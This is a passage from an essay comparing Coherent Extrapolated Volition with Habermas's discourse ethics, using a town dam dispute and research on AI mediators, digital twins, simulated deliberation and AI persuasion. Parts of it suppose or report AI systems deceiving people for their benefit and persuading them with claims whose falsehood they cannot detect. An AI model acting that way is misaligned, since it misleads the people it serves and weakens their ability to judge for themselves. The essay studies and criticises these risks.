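In their 2026 position paper, Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that would settle some of this in advance. They describe CEV as "volitional all the way down", meaning that its only standard of correctness is what humanity would want. An AI following CEV would therefore deceive people if it concluded that idealized people endorse some kinds of benevolent deception. The minimum standard would forbid this deception, whatever anybody wanted.

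The structure comes from constrained optimization, in which one maximizes a quantity within fixed limits. The AI tries to solve the user's problem as competently as possible. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are the limits, and no gain in competence justifies breaking them. If the AI cannot solve the problem within these limits, it can always refuse.

Kazeev and Phan explain that honesty has to be a limit in this scheme because flattering beliefs often do people good. A patient with exaggerated confidence in a treatment is more likely to keep taking it, and a runner whose coach overstates her chances may train harder. An AI that researchers graded only on outcomes would learn to lie to people for their own benefit. Kazeev and Phan call such paternalism the mirror image of sycophancy, in which an AI lies to win approval. They would let an AI choose what to emphasize and when to bring up bad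 news, as an honest doctor does, but not make anything up.

The doctor who hid his patient's diagnosis would fail this standard, even if he had correctly predicted that she would thank him. This improves on relying on later approval, because an observer can apply the standard before anyone knows how the patient will feel. But the standard rules out only certain means. If the law allowed it, an AI could openly forbid the mountaineer to climb and still meet the standard. The standard also gives the mountaineer little right to an explanation, because an AI that refuses to speak stays within every limit.

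Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that their standard is itself a product of Western culture after the Enlightenment. They grant that any defence they offer comes from within some tradition, but reply that each item has an external benchmark. Accuracy is judged against the facts and honesty against what the speaker believes, whereas views about gender roles have no such benchmark. The distinction is useful, but it does not show who may impose the items on people who would rank them differently. A family that values gentleness above candour at a deathbed understands what honesty is and still ranks it lower. Kazeev and Phan also want developers to publish the standard with its rationale and let affected communities challenge it, which would give such a family a way to object, though probably only in a language model company's terms. CEV as Yudkowsky describes it has no such procedure.

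### Can discourse ethics escape the charge?

Berlin's argument is also a problem for Habermas. In the 1962 interview, which the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library reproduces, Berlin describes a second idea of freedom, on which I am free as long as I or my people govern me, however closely they control my life. Habermas hopes that people will regard themselves as authors of the norms they live under. If the bakers outvote Tomas and then tell him that he is obeying only himself, they are impersonating him. (U) does not permit this, because a norm that Tomas cannot accept is not valid. But real meetings have to end, and those who win the vote are always tempted to tell the person who lost that he would have agreed if he had been reasonable.

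The temptation is greatest for critics of ideology, who argue that oppression can shape what people believe they need. The women whose society taught them that nature fixes the relations between the sexes say they are content, but a critic may reply that their contentment is distorted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that in the early 1970s Habermas himself explored the idea that social critics could appeal to "suppressed generalizable interests". Anyone who appeals to interests that people do not express needs some way of knowing what those interests are, and may end up claiming to know the women's real selves.

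Habermas had already worked out an answer in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), using psychoanalysis as his model. *Psychoanalysis and the Methodology of Critique* explains that, on this model, the critic stands to a disordered society as an analyst stands to a patient, and that Habermas understood psychoanalysis as a "methodical self-reflection". Suppose an analyst suggests that a man's quarrels with his employer repeat his old quarrels with his father. On Habermas's view, even if the suggestion fits everything she has observed, she does not know that it is right until the man recognizes himself in it and can use it to understand his own life. Similarly, a critic who calls the women's contentment distorted has only a hypothesis until the women confirm it.

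This is nearly the reverse of CEV. Yudkowsky counts a wish as part of Fred's volition if Fred would come to see it as obvious after long education and argument. Habermas's analyst has to wait until the patient has actually seen it. She can think she understands him better than he understands himself, which is the first claim Berlin lists, but she can't say that he already agrees.

The model has its own difficulties. Analysts expect patients to resist painful truths, so an analyst may keep pressing an interpretation the patient rejects until he gives in. His agreement may then be a product of the treatment, like the contentment of the converted 20%. A patient also usually comes because he is suffering, and he can stop coming. But the women never asked for a critic, and the men who benefit from the customs do not want a cure. It is unclear who could accept an interpretation on behalf of a whole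 society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas McCarthy similarly noted that Habermas's theory of crises in capitalism was not addressed to anybody who might change society, so it could serve only as a diagnosis.

Habermas later left this kind of criticism to citizens. The critic can still tell the women that nature fixes nothing of the sort, but she speaks as one participant among others, and they have the same right to say what they need. Herbert Schnädelbach and Charles Taylor complained that a theorist who holds back like this can point out where criticism might begin but can never justify a criticism. Their complaint has some merit, because if the women hear the critic out and still prefer the old customs, Habermas gives her no higher authority to appeal to.

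He does give her an argument, though. If fear or false teaching produced the women's agreement, it does not show that the customs are valid, and she can deny that the men who benefit are entitled to cite it. She can argue this without a theory of what the women really want. If she goes further and has the customs banned on the grounds that free and well-informed women would reject them, she is acting on a prediction of their wishes, and she owes them the same justification that the builders of a CEV would.

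## What happens when people still disagree after idealization?

People can follow every rule of discourse and still disagree. An AI could also extrapolate everyone's volition correctly and find that their wiser selves want incompatible things. Since people often have to decide before they agree, both theories need some account of what to do when disagreement remains.

### A town and its river

Suppose a town of 100 people is deciding whether to dam its river. The dam would stop the spring floods and supply cheap electricity, but the reservoir would cover a side valley where ten residents have farms. To apply CEV, we can treat these 100 people as all of humanity and have an AI give each extrapolated wish a strength from 0 to 1, then add up the strengths on each side. Yudkowsky specifies neither these strengths nor a rule for adding them, so this is only one way CEV could combine people's wishes.

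| | For the dam | Against the dam | CEV | Discourse ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak support | 60 people at 0.1 (total 6) | 10 people at 0.9 (total 9) | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Strong support | 90 people at 0.9 (total 81) | 10 people at 0.9 (total 9) | May permit it | Does not permit it |
| Predicted agreement | 90 people today, all 100 after learning more | 10 people today, nobody after learning more | May permit it now | Waits for the ten to accept |

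In the case where support for the dam is weak, 60 people would mildly like cheaper electricity, 30 do not care, and the ten farmers are desperate to keep their land. The dam fails under Yudkowsky's coherence rules, which let a strong minority outweigh a lukewarm majority. It also fails (U), but for a different reason: the farmers cannot accept losing their farms so that their neighbours can save a little on their bills. If each farmer's wish had a strength of only 0.5, the farmers' total would be 5, and the dam's supporters would outweigh them with 6. Under (U), the farmers would still be entitled to refuse if they had good reasons, no matter how many neighbours would each save a little.

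Now suppose a flood has drowned several people, and ninety residents badly want the dam. They outweigh the farmers by 81 to 9. Yudkowsky originally wanted opposition to count for more than support, but the farmers would win only if each of their objections counted more than nine times as much as a neighbour's support. He also required that a coherent wish face no strong disagreement. Ten farmers who feel this strongly might be enough to block the dam, but he set no threshold, so CEV may permit it. (U) does not, because the farmers cannot accept a norm that lets their neighbours flood them out.

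But (U) does not clearly support leaving the river alone either. Suppose the farmers propose a norm against ever flooding another person's land without consent. The ninety would have to live with deadly floods for the sake of ten farms, and they may have equally good reasons to refuse. If both norms fail, the town has no valid rule, and the river stays as it is only because nobody has built anything. Requiring unanimity therefore helps whoever is content with the present situation.

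It also gives each farmer a reason to hold out for a better price. Participants in discourse are supposed to be sincere, but the neighbours may not be able to tell a bluff from a real objection. CEV has an advantage here because an AI with accurate models of the farmers would know how much they really minded.

In the last case, the farmers object because they have heard that the land the town is offering in exchange is barren. In fact the soil is good, and the AI predicts that all ten would accept the exchange after farming the new land for a season. CEV may permit the dam now, based on what they would want then. Habermas would have the town show them the land and wait for their answer, unless "could accept" in (U) means only that somebody can correctly predict their acceptance. On that reading, the town could start building under either theory.

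The town still has a good practical reason to ask the farmers. Asking takes one season, and if the forecast is wrong, the town finds out before the valley is flooded. A farmer might agree that the soil is excellent and still refuse because her parents are buried in the valley, and an AI whose model of farmers was mostly about crops could have missed this.

### Revising, bargaining and voting

Building a dam is also a political decision, and Habermas does not require every political decision to satisfy (U). *Between Facts and Norms* gives a separate principle of democracy. Under this principle, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a statute is legitimate only if it can win the assent of all citizens in a legally constituted process of legislation. Citizens may support a law for moral reasons, for practical ones, or because it suits the kind of community they want to be. They may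 also reach fair compromises. Bohman notes in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State* that Habermas embeds the principles of participatory democracy in an account of political and legal institutions rather than defending it directly. These institutions can act when discussion has not produced unanimity.

The residents can first try to change the proposal. The farmers reject a norm that lets a town flood people's land whenever most residents want to. They might accept one that allows flooding only when lives are at risk and no other protection would work, and that gives the owners equally good land of their choice. If the same reasons convince everyone, the revised norm satisfies (U).

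In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas hoped that people would find norms that serve interests they all share, but he allowed for various kinds of compromise where they could not. If no revision satisfies everyone, the town might compromise by building a lower dam that floods only five of the farms and paying all ten families. The farmers would accept for the money and the others for the electricity, so the deal would be closer to a contract than to agreement on a shared norm.

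Whether the deal is fair depends on how they reach it. Habermas expects people to bargain under conditions they could all accept in a discussion. If the town threatens to close the road to the valley, the farmers' signatures are little evidence that the deal is fair. Habermas's condition is hard to meet, because ninety people may be able to build without the farmers, who have little to offer except their consent.

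If bargaining fails too, the town can vote. Habermas accepts majority decisions as a way to close a discussion for now, provided the losers can keep arguing and try to win the next vote. A farmer who loses doesn't have to admit she was wrong. The "assent of all citizens" then probably has to mean that everyone can accept how the town decides, because the farmers don't accept the decision itself.

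This works better for a tax than for a dam, because the council can repeal a tax next year. If it drains the reservoir after ten years, the farmers will get back a valley covered in mud. The town could require a larger majority for decisions that it cannot easily undo, though the ninety would still have enough votes.

Habermas also holds that legitimate laws may not contradict basic moral principles. That would protect the farmers if a valid norm forbade the dam. But if neither the farmers' norm nor their neighbours' passes (U), morality leaves the question open and the vote has to settle it.

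The political scientist William Riker and others of the "Rochester School" have a more radical objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think it an illusion that laws could serve a common good or the equal interests of all. Votes can certainly fail to reveal a common will. Suppose the residents rank three options like this:

- 34 people prefer a high dam, then a low dam, then no dam.
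- 33 people prefer a low dam, then no dam, then a high dam.
- 33 people prefer no dam, then a high dam, then a low dam.

The high dam beats the low dam by 67 to 33, the low dam beats no dam by 67 to 33, and no dam beats the high dam by 66 to 34. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. Discussion may remove the problem by changing how people rank the options, but Habermas cannot guarantee that it will. An AI that adds up how strongly people feel about each option always gets a consistent ranking, but it has to assume that it can compare strength of feeling between people.

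### Leaving options open

If Yudkowsky's AI cannot predict what humanity will choose, it should leave the options open until people decide. For the dam, this mostly means not building it. The town can still build it next year if the valley is left unflooded, whereas flooding the valley would permanently remove one of the options. But waiting does not keep every option open, because people could drown next spring.

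A very powerful AI might have a better option. Most of the ninety want safety and electricity more than they want a dam. If the AI could provide both another way, the dispute would largely disappear without anyone changing their mind. Only people who love a wild river and people who would be proud to have tamed it would still disagree, because cheap power wouldn't settle their dispute.

The rule about waiting also protects a minority less than it seems to. Yudkowsky made the coherence rules optional, so a large enough majority might be able to replace the whole procedure, including any caution about steering people where they disagree.

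### The cost of waiting

Suppose each spring brings a 2% chance of a deadly flood. The risk is then 2% over one year of talks and about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵) over five. Suppose also that the talks have a one-in-four chance of producing a plan that protects the town and saves the farms.

If we simply compare expected losses, waiting a year is worthwhile when destroying the farms needlessly would be more than 8% as bad as the flood (0.02 ÷ 0.25 = 0.08). For a five-year wait, the threshold is about 38%. A short discussion therefore protects against a needless loss at little added risk, but a long one needs a much better justification, especially if most of the good ideas come up in the first year.

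Habermas could object that this calculation weighs some people's farms against other people's lives on a single scale, whereas (U) requires a norm that each of them can accept. But anyone who insists on waiting for unanimity also puts people at risk from the flood without their agreement.

The forum post *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* describes a similar problem for an AI that tries to maximize well-being. The AI has to weigh the benefit of learning more about the consequences against the time this takes, because good options may disappear while it calculates. Most people who see a drowning child help at once, without checking whether the child is pretending. In the town, this reasoning would justify evacuating the valley without a meeting on the night of a flood, but not building a permanent reservoir, since nobody can build one that night and there will be time to talk afterwards.

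Acting on today's agreement can also do harm. Suppose all 100 residents want the dam, but silt will fill the reservoir within twenty years and everybody will regret building it. If CEV predicted this correctly, it would stop the dam now. Without that forecast, the residents might approve the dam unanimously and discover the mistake too late. Habermas would not object to someone presenting the forecast at the meeting, where the residents could question it before they decided.

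Yudkowsky wants speed mainly to keep a careless project from killing everyone. His one piece of advice for humanity after that danger passes is to take things slowly.

### An unkind majority

Some disagreements might persist because most people are selfish. Some readers think human beings are too rotten for CEV to work. Yudkowsky replies that they must be comparing people with a nicer ideal, and that this ideal came from a human brain, so an extrapolation might find it there too.

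This shows that some people have a better standard, but not that most people do, or that those who have it would act on it. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, though he calls this intuition "worthless reasoning". Ordinary people seldom appear in history books. He worries that perhaps only 20% of people are kind or would become kind, and that everyone else just enjoys repeating stories about kind people.

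Selfishness would be enough to stop the other 80% from voting themselves into hell, but they might rewrite the procedure to consider only themselves. In the town, eighty selfish residents with wishes of strength 0.9 would outweigh twenty kind ones with equally strong wishes by 72 to 18. The eighty could flood the twenty's land and then remove them from the electoral roll.

Habermas could perhaps accept the first decision as the result of a fair vote, but not the second. He accepts majority decisions only if the losers can still challenge them, and after the second decision the twenty could not. CEV has no equivalent condition. Yudkowsky says that he would refuse to help with some things even if people coherently wanted them, and that a CEV might properly refuse as well. But he will not write these refusals into the program, so they would have to come from the extrapolated wishes, which the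 eighty would dominate in this case.

He fears that he would get such a rule wrong. He also asks how ashamed the programmers would be if they had meddled because they did not trust their fellow humans, when CEV would have led to a kinder humanity without their meddling. This appeal to shame is weak, since they would presumably be far more ashamed if they had trusted the eighty and been wrong.

### Do wiser people agree?

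CEV depends on some convergence, but Yudkowsky does not base his hope on everyone discovering a single true morality. He thinks it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory exists, and he thinks people will have to find the answer by making decisions. He guesses that extrapolated wishes are more likely to agree when the need is more obvious. If so, agreement is more likely on preventing another fatal flood than on whether a wild river is beautiful.

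The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that even one person's wishes may have no definite end point. It compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about a simulated grid. In other circumstances, the hunter-gatherer might have become a vegetarian mathematician. Both sets of values would have been his, and according to the post, neither is what he "really" wants.

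The post adds that learning meant to help people reach their goals can instead replace those goals. Its example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Someone might be inclined to cooperate, study game theory, and then decide to betray. He may have learned how to get what he wanted, or he may now want something else.

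One commenter replied that the AI would ask the wiser selves what the earlier self should want, not what they now want for themselves, just as people can recommend a film they don't want to watch again. This is Railton's second step. It works well for films, but less well if the forager's wiser self has come to think hunting is cruel, because his advice will then reflect his new values. Another commenter argued that the forager and the scientist may share deeper aims, such as winning status. That may be true, but two people who both want status can still want incompatible things. For example, both may want to be chief of the same tribe.

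The forager's case also makes it less clear what it means for an AI to predict that the ten farmers would accept the dam after learning more. They might come to admire the dam if they spent years studying engineering, but oppose it more strongly than before if they studied river ecology instead. Yudkowsky would count this as spread and have the AI be more cautious. A third commenter suspected that there are endlessly many stable utopias that people would choose and be content with. If so, the AI could be cautious forever without finding a single answer.

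### Living with disagreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, object to the idea that a society has a deep objective which everyone's better self would endorse, so that all disagreement comes from misunderstanding. They cite Yudkowsky's essay in describing this idea. In their view, societies contain a great deal of misalignment "that cannot be argued away". People can live together anyway because they have ways of resolving conflicts, including a shared sense of what behaviour is appropriate.

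They compare this with moderating an online community. A moderator needs to know what is acceptable there, partly from written rules and partly from how people dealt with earlier disruptions, but she does not need the members to share a goal. Similarly, if the town's council has always settled disputes about the river, the farmers may go along with its decision because that is how the town does things, even though nobody has persuaded them.

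The criticism is not entirely fair to Yudkowsky, who doubts that there is one moral theory for everyone to find and wants the AI to do little where people's wishes conflict. But if most disputes persist, CEV will leave most of them to councils, courts and customs. A theory of how those work then matters more than a theory of what people would ultimately want.

Customs can also keep the peace unfairly. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilize bad behaviour. If the town's custom allowed only the largest landowners to vote on the river, everyone might be used to it, but a farmer with a few acres would still need some standard for objecting to it.

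Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, looks for such a standard without expecting people to agree about morality as a whole. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reason alone would probably not convince everybody else. Building the theory into powerful machines would then impose it on people who don't accept it. He proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. He takes from Rawls the idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. For example, some people favour human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because such rights have reduced suffering in practice.

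This is easier to reach than agreement under (U), because the same reasons do not have to convince everyone. It also covers only a limited subject, so a religious farmer and an atheist engineer could agree about compensation without agreeing about God.

Gabriel also considers using the principles that people would choose from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance". A resident who did not know whether she lived by the river or in the valley would want protection from floods, and good terms for anyone who had to move. That seems to favour a generous compromise, but how generous would depend on how she weighed the risk of being flooded against the risk of having to move.

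People can also disagree about what is fair. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found agreement on five principles, including justice and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they mean and how to apply them. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. He concedes that it may be premature to talk of a consensus, and says a real one would have to give concrete guidance and keep people's support once they had seen it in practice. In the town, everybody might accept that nobody should lose a home without getting an equal one in return. The neighbours may think "equal" means the same number of acres, while the farmer whose parents are buried in the valley may think no other land could be equal.

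## Can AI mediators or simulated participants replace either procedure?

The farmers and their neighbours may agree that anyone who loses land should get equal land, but fail to agree on wording that defines "equal". A mediator could hear each side in private and draft that wording for them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do this. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after Habermas's idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

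### From five opinions to one statement

The people in a group, usually five of them, never talk to one another. One of their questions was whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. A round on a question like this took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph, on average 65 words long, giving an opinion and usually some reasons.
2. A language model, which the researchers had trained on well-rated statements from earlier groups, writes 16 candidate group statements.
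3. A smaller model uses each person's paragraph to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate. This gives a predicted ranking for everyone in the group.
4. The system combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs and gives every person's ranking equal weight.
5. The participants rate and rank a few statements chosen in this way, and each of them writes a private critique of the winner.
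6. The models use the critiques to write and select revised statements. The participants rank these too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

The voting rule always produces a result, even when the majorities form a cycle. In the town's three-way vote on the dam, it would pick the high dam, in effect disregarding the narrowest majority, the 66 people who prefer no dam to a high one.

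The Habermas Machine thus combines real participation with a small-scale prediction of what each person would accept. CEV would act on its predictions, whereas the Habermas Machine uses its predictions only to choose which drafts to show people, who can then reject them. Still, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election that makes this choice did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement.

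### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement that their group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

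The human mediators were amateurs, and they received no feedback to help them revise their drafts. So we can learn little from the result about a professional who could go back to a farmer and ask what she meant. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but the ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarized the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

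Participants preferred the revised statements to the originals about two-thirds of the time. They might have liked the revisions only because they had worked on them for longer, so another 245 people wrote critiques and then compared revisions that used the critiques with revisions that ignored them. They ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher. This modestly supports Habermas's view that people need to answer for themselves, because the models had already been given everyone's opinion and their statements still improved when they were also given the objections.

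The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 60 points (80% minus 20%), and a three-to-two split scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides can move a group of five by 40 points, so this is equivalent to roughly one such change in every five discussions. In the first of three main cohorts, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

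Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their level of agreement did not change. That suggests mediation does more than let people see what others think. The mediator may not need to be an AI, though, because groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement.

By the researchers' analysis of the texts, the system gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. However, participants' own opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. A statement that supports flooding the farmers' valley would not satisfy (U) just because a third of its sentences represented the farmers' views.

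The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population and got similar results. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

### What a group statement leaves open

None of this tests what people would prefer if they were wiser. The smaller model predicts from a paragraph what people would endorse as they are. The system does not check facts either, so if everyone in a group wrongly believes that the land offered to the farmers is barren, it may write a clear and popular statement saying so. Yudkowsky's AI would have to correct that belief first.

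The participants also cannot question one another. For this reason, *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which presents the *Democracy Levels* framework for judging how democratic an AI process is, describes the Habermas Machine as a very controlled form of deliberation. At the bakery, Irena could tell Tomas that his flexibility means late notice for everyone else, and he could reply. With the Habermas Machine, her point would reach him only if it were included in a statement the whole group might like.

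Endorsing a statement also does not make a norm valid. A person may endorse "We disagree about the dam but want the river to be safe" without accepting any rule about who may flood whose land. (U) requires that a norm be acceptable to everyone affected, but all the participants were adults, so the groups that discussed voting at 16 did not include anyone of that age.

Little depended on the results, either. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues point out that the system relies on people giving their opinions sincerely. If the decision were about a real dam, a farmer might exaggerate her opposition to pull the statement towards her view, and she might get better at this after a few rounds.

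### Critics and successors

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. Most later work criticizes the system or extends it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts an objection by Volpe (2025), who argues that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with the theory it is named after. For Habermas, people who argue already suppose that reasons could bring them to agree, but it does not follow that someone should arrange the discussion to produce as much agreement as possible. The objection seems right as a reading of Habermas, since a system built to maximize agreement could do so by steering the group away from the hardest questions. The designers can partly reply that the system can write a statement of what the group still disagrees about.

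The same paper reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. For an earlier version of the system, the designers tried rules that ranged from weighing everyone's preferences equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. In the town, the first would favour the ninety who want the dam, while the second would favour whichever farmer minds most. The participants did not choose the rule, although they do choose among the statements.

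*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the experimental findings but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy. The designers concede that people who never meet may not build the trust they need to carry out an agreement. They reply that in-person meetings exclude everyone who doesn't fit in the room.

They also worry about errors in the predictions. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write standard English, so Irena's written English might count against her even though her accent no longer would. The follow-up suggests showing participants what the model predicts about them so they can correct it. This would be an improvement by Habermas's standard, because Irena could then reject an answer the model had given on her behalf.

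For a town of 1,000, the designers suggest 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among all 100. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage. The designers have tested only small groups, and they expect that one statement for a very large group might be too bland to be useful.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A town that relied on an AI mediator could therefore end up with an agreement among only the residents who trusted it.

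*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that human attention limits how much people can participate. However fast the mediator is, they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. But Habermas wants people to read, answer and change their minds themselves. The proposal saves them time by replacing actual acceptance with predicted acceptance, and it can work only if a model can stand in for a particular person.

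### Can a model stand in for one person?

A digital twin is a model of a specific individual. The best-known results come from Park and colleagues, who interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins scored 0.83 on questions from the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, and 0.86 when they also had the person's answers to other surveys. They scored only 0.66 on economic games, in which players decide what to do with money.

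These scores account for people not always repeating their own answers. If Irena gives the same answer to 80 out of 100 questions when asked again, and her twin matches 68 of her answers, the twin's score is 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85. That score is less impressive than it seems, because a model given only people's demographic details scored 0.74 on the survey.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, using twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that these twins had done well on familiar material, reaching about 88% of people's own consistency. Peng and colleagues gave the same people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics and privacy to luxury goods.

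To score accuracy, they took the gap between each twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range, and subtracted it from 1. If Irena answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the gap is one sixth of the range, so the twin scores 0.83.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
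| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy. They improved the correlation, which measures whether people who score higher than others have twins who score higher than other twins, but at 0.20 it is still weak. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from personality tests. A model can achieve low average error by guessing what people are usually like, so low error is not evidence that it has captured the individual.

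The twins did better at estimating averages. Peng and colleagues calculate that the mean answer of all the twins was about as close to the true mean as the mean answer of ten real people would be. The bakery owner could therefore estimate her staff's average answer about as well by asking ten of them instead of using twins.

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins differed too little from one another, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases, and were more rational than the people they copied. A defender of CEV might welcome the extra rationality, since an extrapolated person is supposed to think better than the actual one, but the extrapolation has to begin with the actual person. If a twin has lost whatever distinguishes Irena from other bakers, we can learn from its faultless reasoning only what a sensible baker might want, which could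 easily leave out her father.

### Can models hold the discussion?

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave language models 640 fictional Korean identities, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked them to choose between two positions on eight policy questions. Across six models, the share choosing a position differed from the share in national surveys by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points. The main model was no better than chance at predicting which of two demographic groups would favour a position more. Two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of options almost half the time, whereas two real people did so at most 8% of the time.

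The researchers then put the simulated citizens into groups of six for three rounds of debate. Participants gave reasons, responded to one another and stayed respectful, and between 35% and 50% changed sides. But in five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same on average when each participant could see only its own earlier turns. Seeing what others wrote made some difference within individual groups, mostly on the one question where the simulated citizens had been divided at the start.

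Starting with more realistic simulated participants did not solve the problem. Jang and colleagues used survey records from 498 respondents to simulate a panel of South Korean citizens that deliberated in 2017 about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The simulated citizens failed to reproduce either the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated 100 real groups that had tried to solve a logic puzzle, in which people decide which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. Each simulated participant started with the answer that one real participant had given before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every real participant had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups when the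 model answered in its ordinary chat mode and 96% when it reasoned at length first.

The agreement did not mean that the groups had found the right answer. Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the model could not rely on a solution it had already seen. In the reasoning mode, 74% of all groups then agreed on a wrong answer and 25% on the right one. Hiding the participants' messages from one another had little effect in this mode, where 91% of the groups still agreed, but in chat mode it cut agreement from 87% to 31%. This suggests that simulated participants can sometimes influence one another. Shao tested mainly one model on one kind of puzzle, although a second model also agreed too often.

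The two studies are most relevant to CEV where Yudkowsky asks the AI to model people who have "grown up farther together". A simulated conversation can contain good arguments and changes of mind without showing how real people would influence one another. If the simulated people also agree too easily, the AI will overestimate how much humanity's extrapolated volitions cohere and act where it should have left people's options open.

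Better models may fix some of these problems, which don't show that discussion is impossible to simulate. But Jang and colleagues could discover their models' errors because a real panel had met in 2017. No such check exists for an extrapolated volition, so anyone who claims to have simulated one has to rely on the method's results on questions with known answers. So far it does badly on many of them.

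### Moving opinion without better reasons

A mediator that people accept could still lead them to agree for the wrong reasons. A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*), shows how this might happen. The revised version describes four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

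The AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. The AI also raised more money for a charity than professional fundraisers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims explained 75%. Participants were almost no more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false.

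In an ideal discussion, only the better argument moves people. People who cannot tell true claims from false ones are in a poor position to know whether a better argument has moved them. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues cannot rule out that someone who hears 37 claims is more likely to hear the one that ought to convince her.

These systems had instructions to persuade, whereas the Habermas Machine only looks for a statement that the group will endorse. Its statements averaged 126 words, which leaves little room for many claims. Tessler and colleagues also checked whether people moved towards whichever side the statements leaned to, and found no significant relationship. That is reassuring about political slant, but it does not show whether the reasons in the statements were good. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to change their views, but given Hackenburg's findings,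 we should probably not put much weight on those reports, since people may not notice what is influencing them.

The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Tessler's team measured agreement right after the discussions, so it is unclear how much of the eight-point rise would last. If a town signs a contract for a dam on the day its residents agree, many of them may change their minds before the dam is built.

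AI can also help a discussion without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to word messages. The two people still talked to each other, and the person with the assistant could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but neither changed their policy positions.

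### Three ways to combine the procedures

If models are not good enough to replace people, they might still work alongside them. The possible designs differ in how much they leave to the people affected:

| Design | Who takes part | Who idealizes | Who can be overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation as advice | The people affected | The AI's designers, though participants can challenge them | The AI, and whoever loses a vote |
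| A mandate that the public can revoke | The people affected, when they grant, review or withdraw the mandate | The public sets the terms and the AI applies them | Individuals while the mandate lasts, and the AI when it ends |
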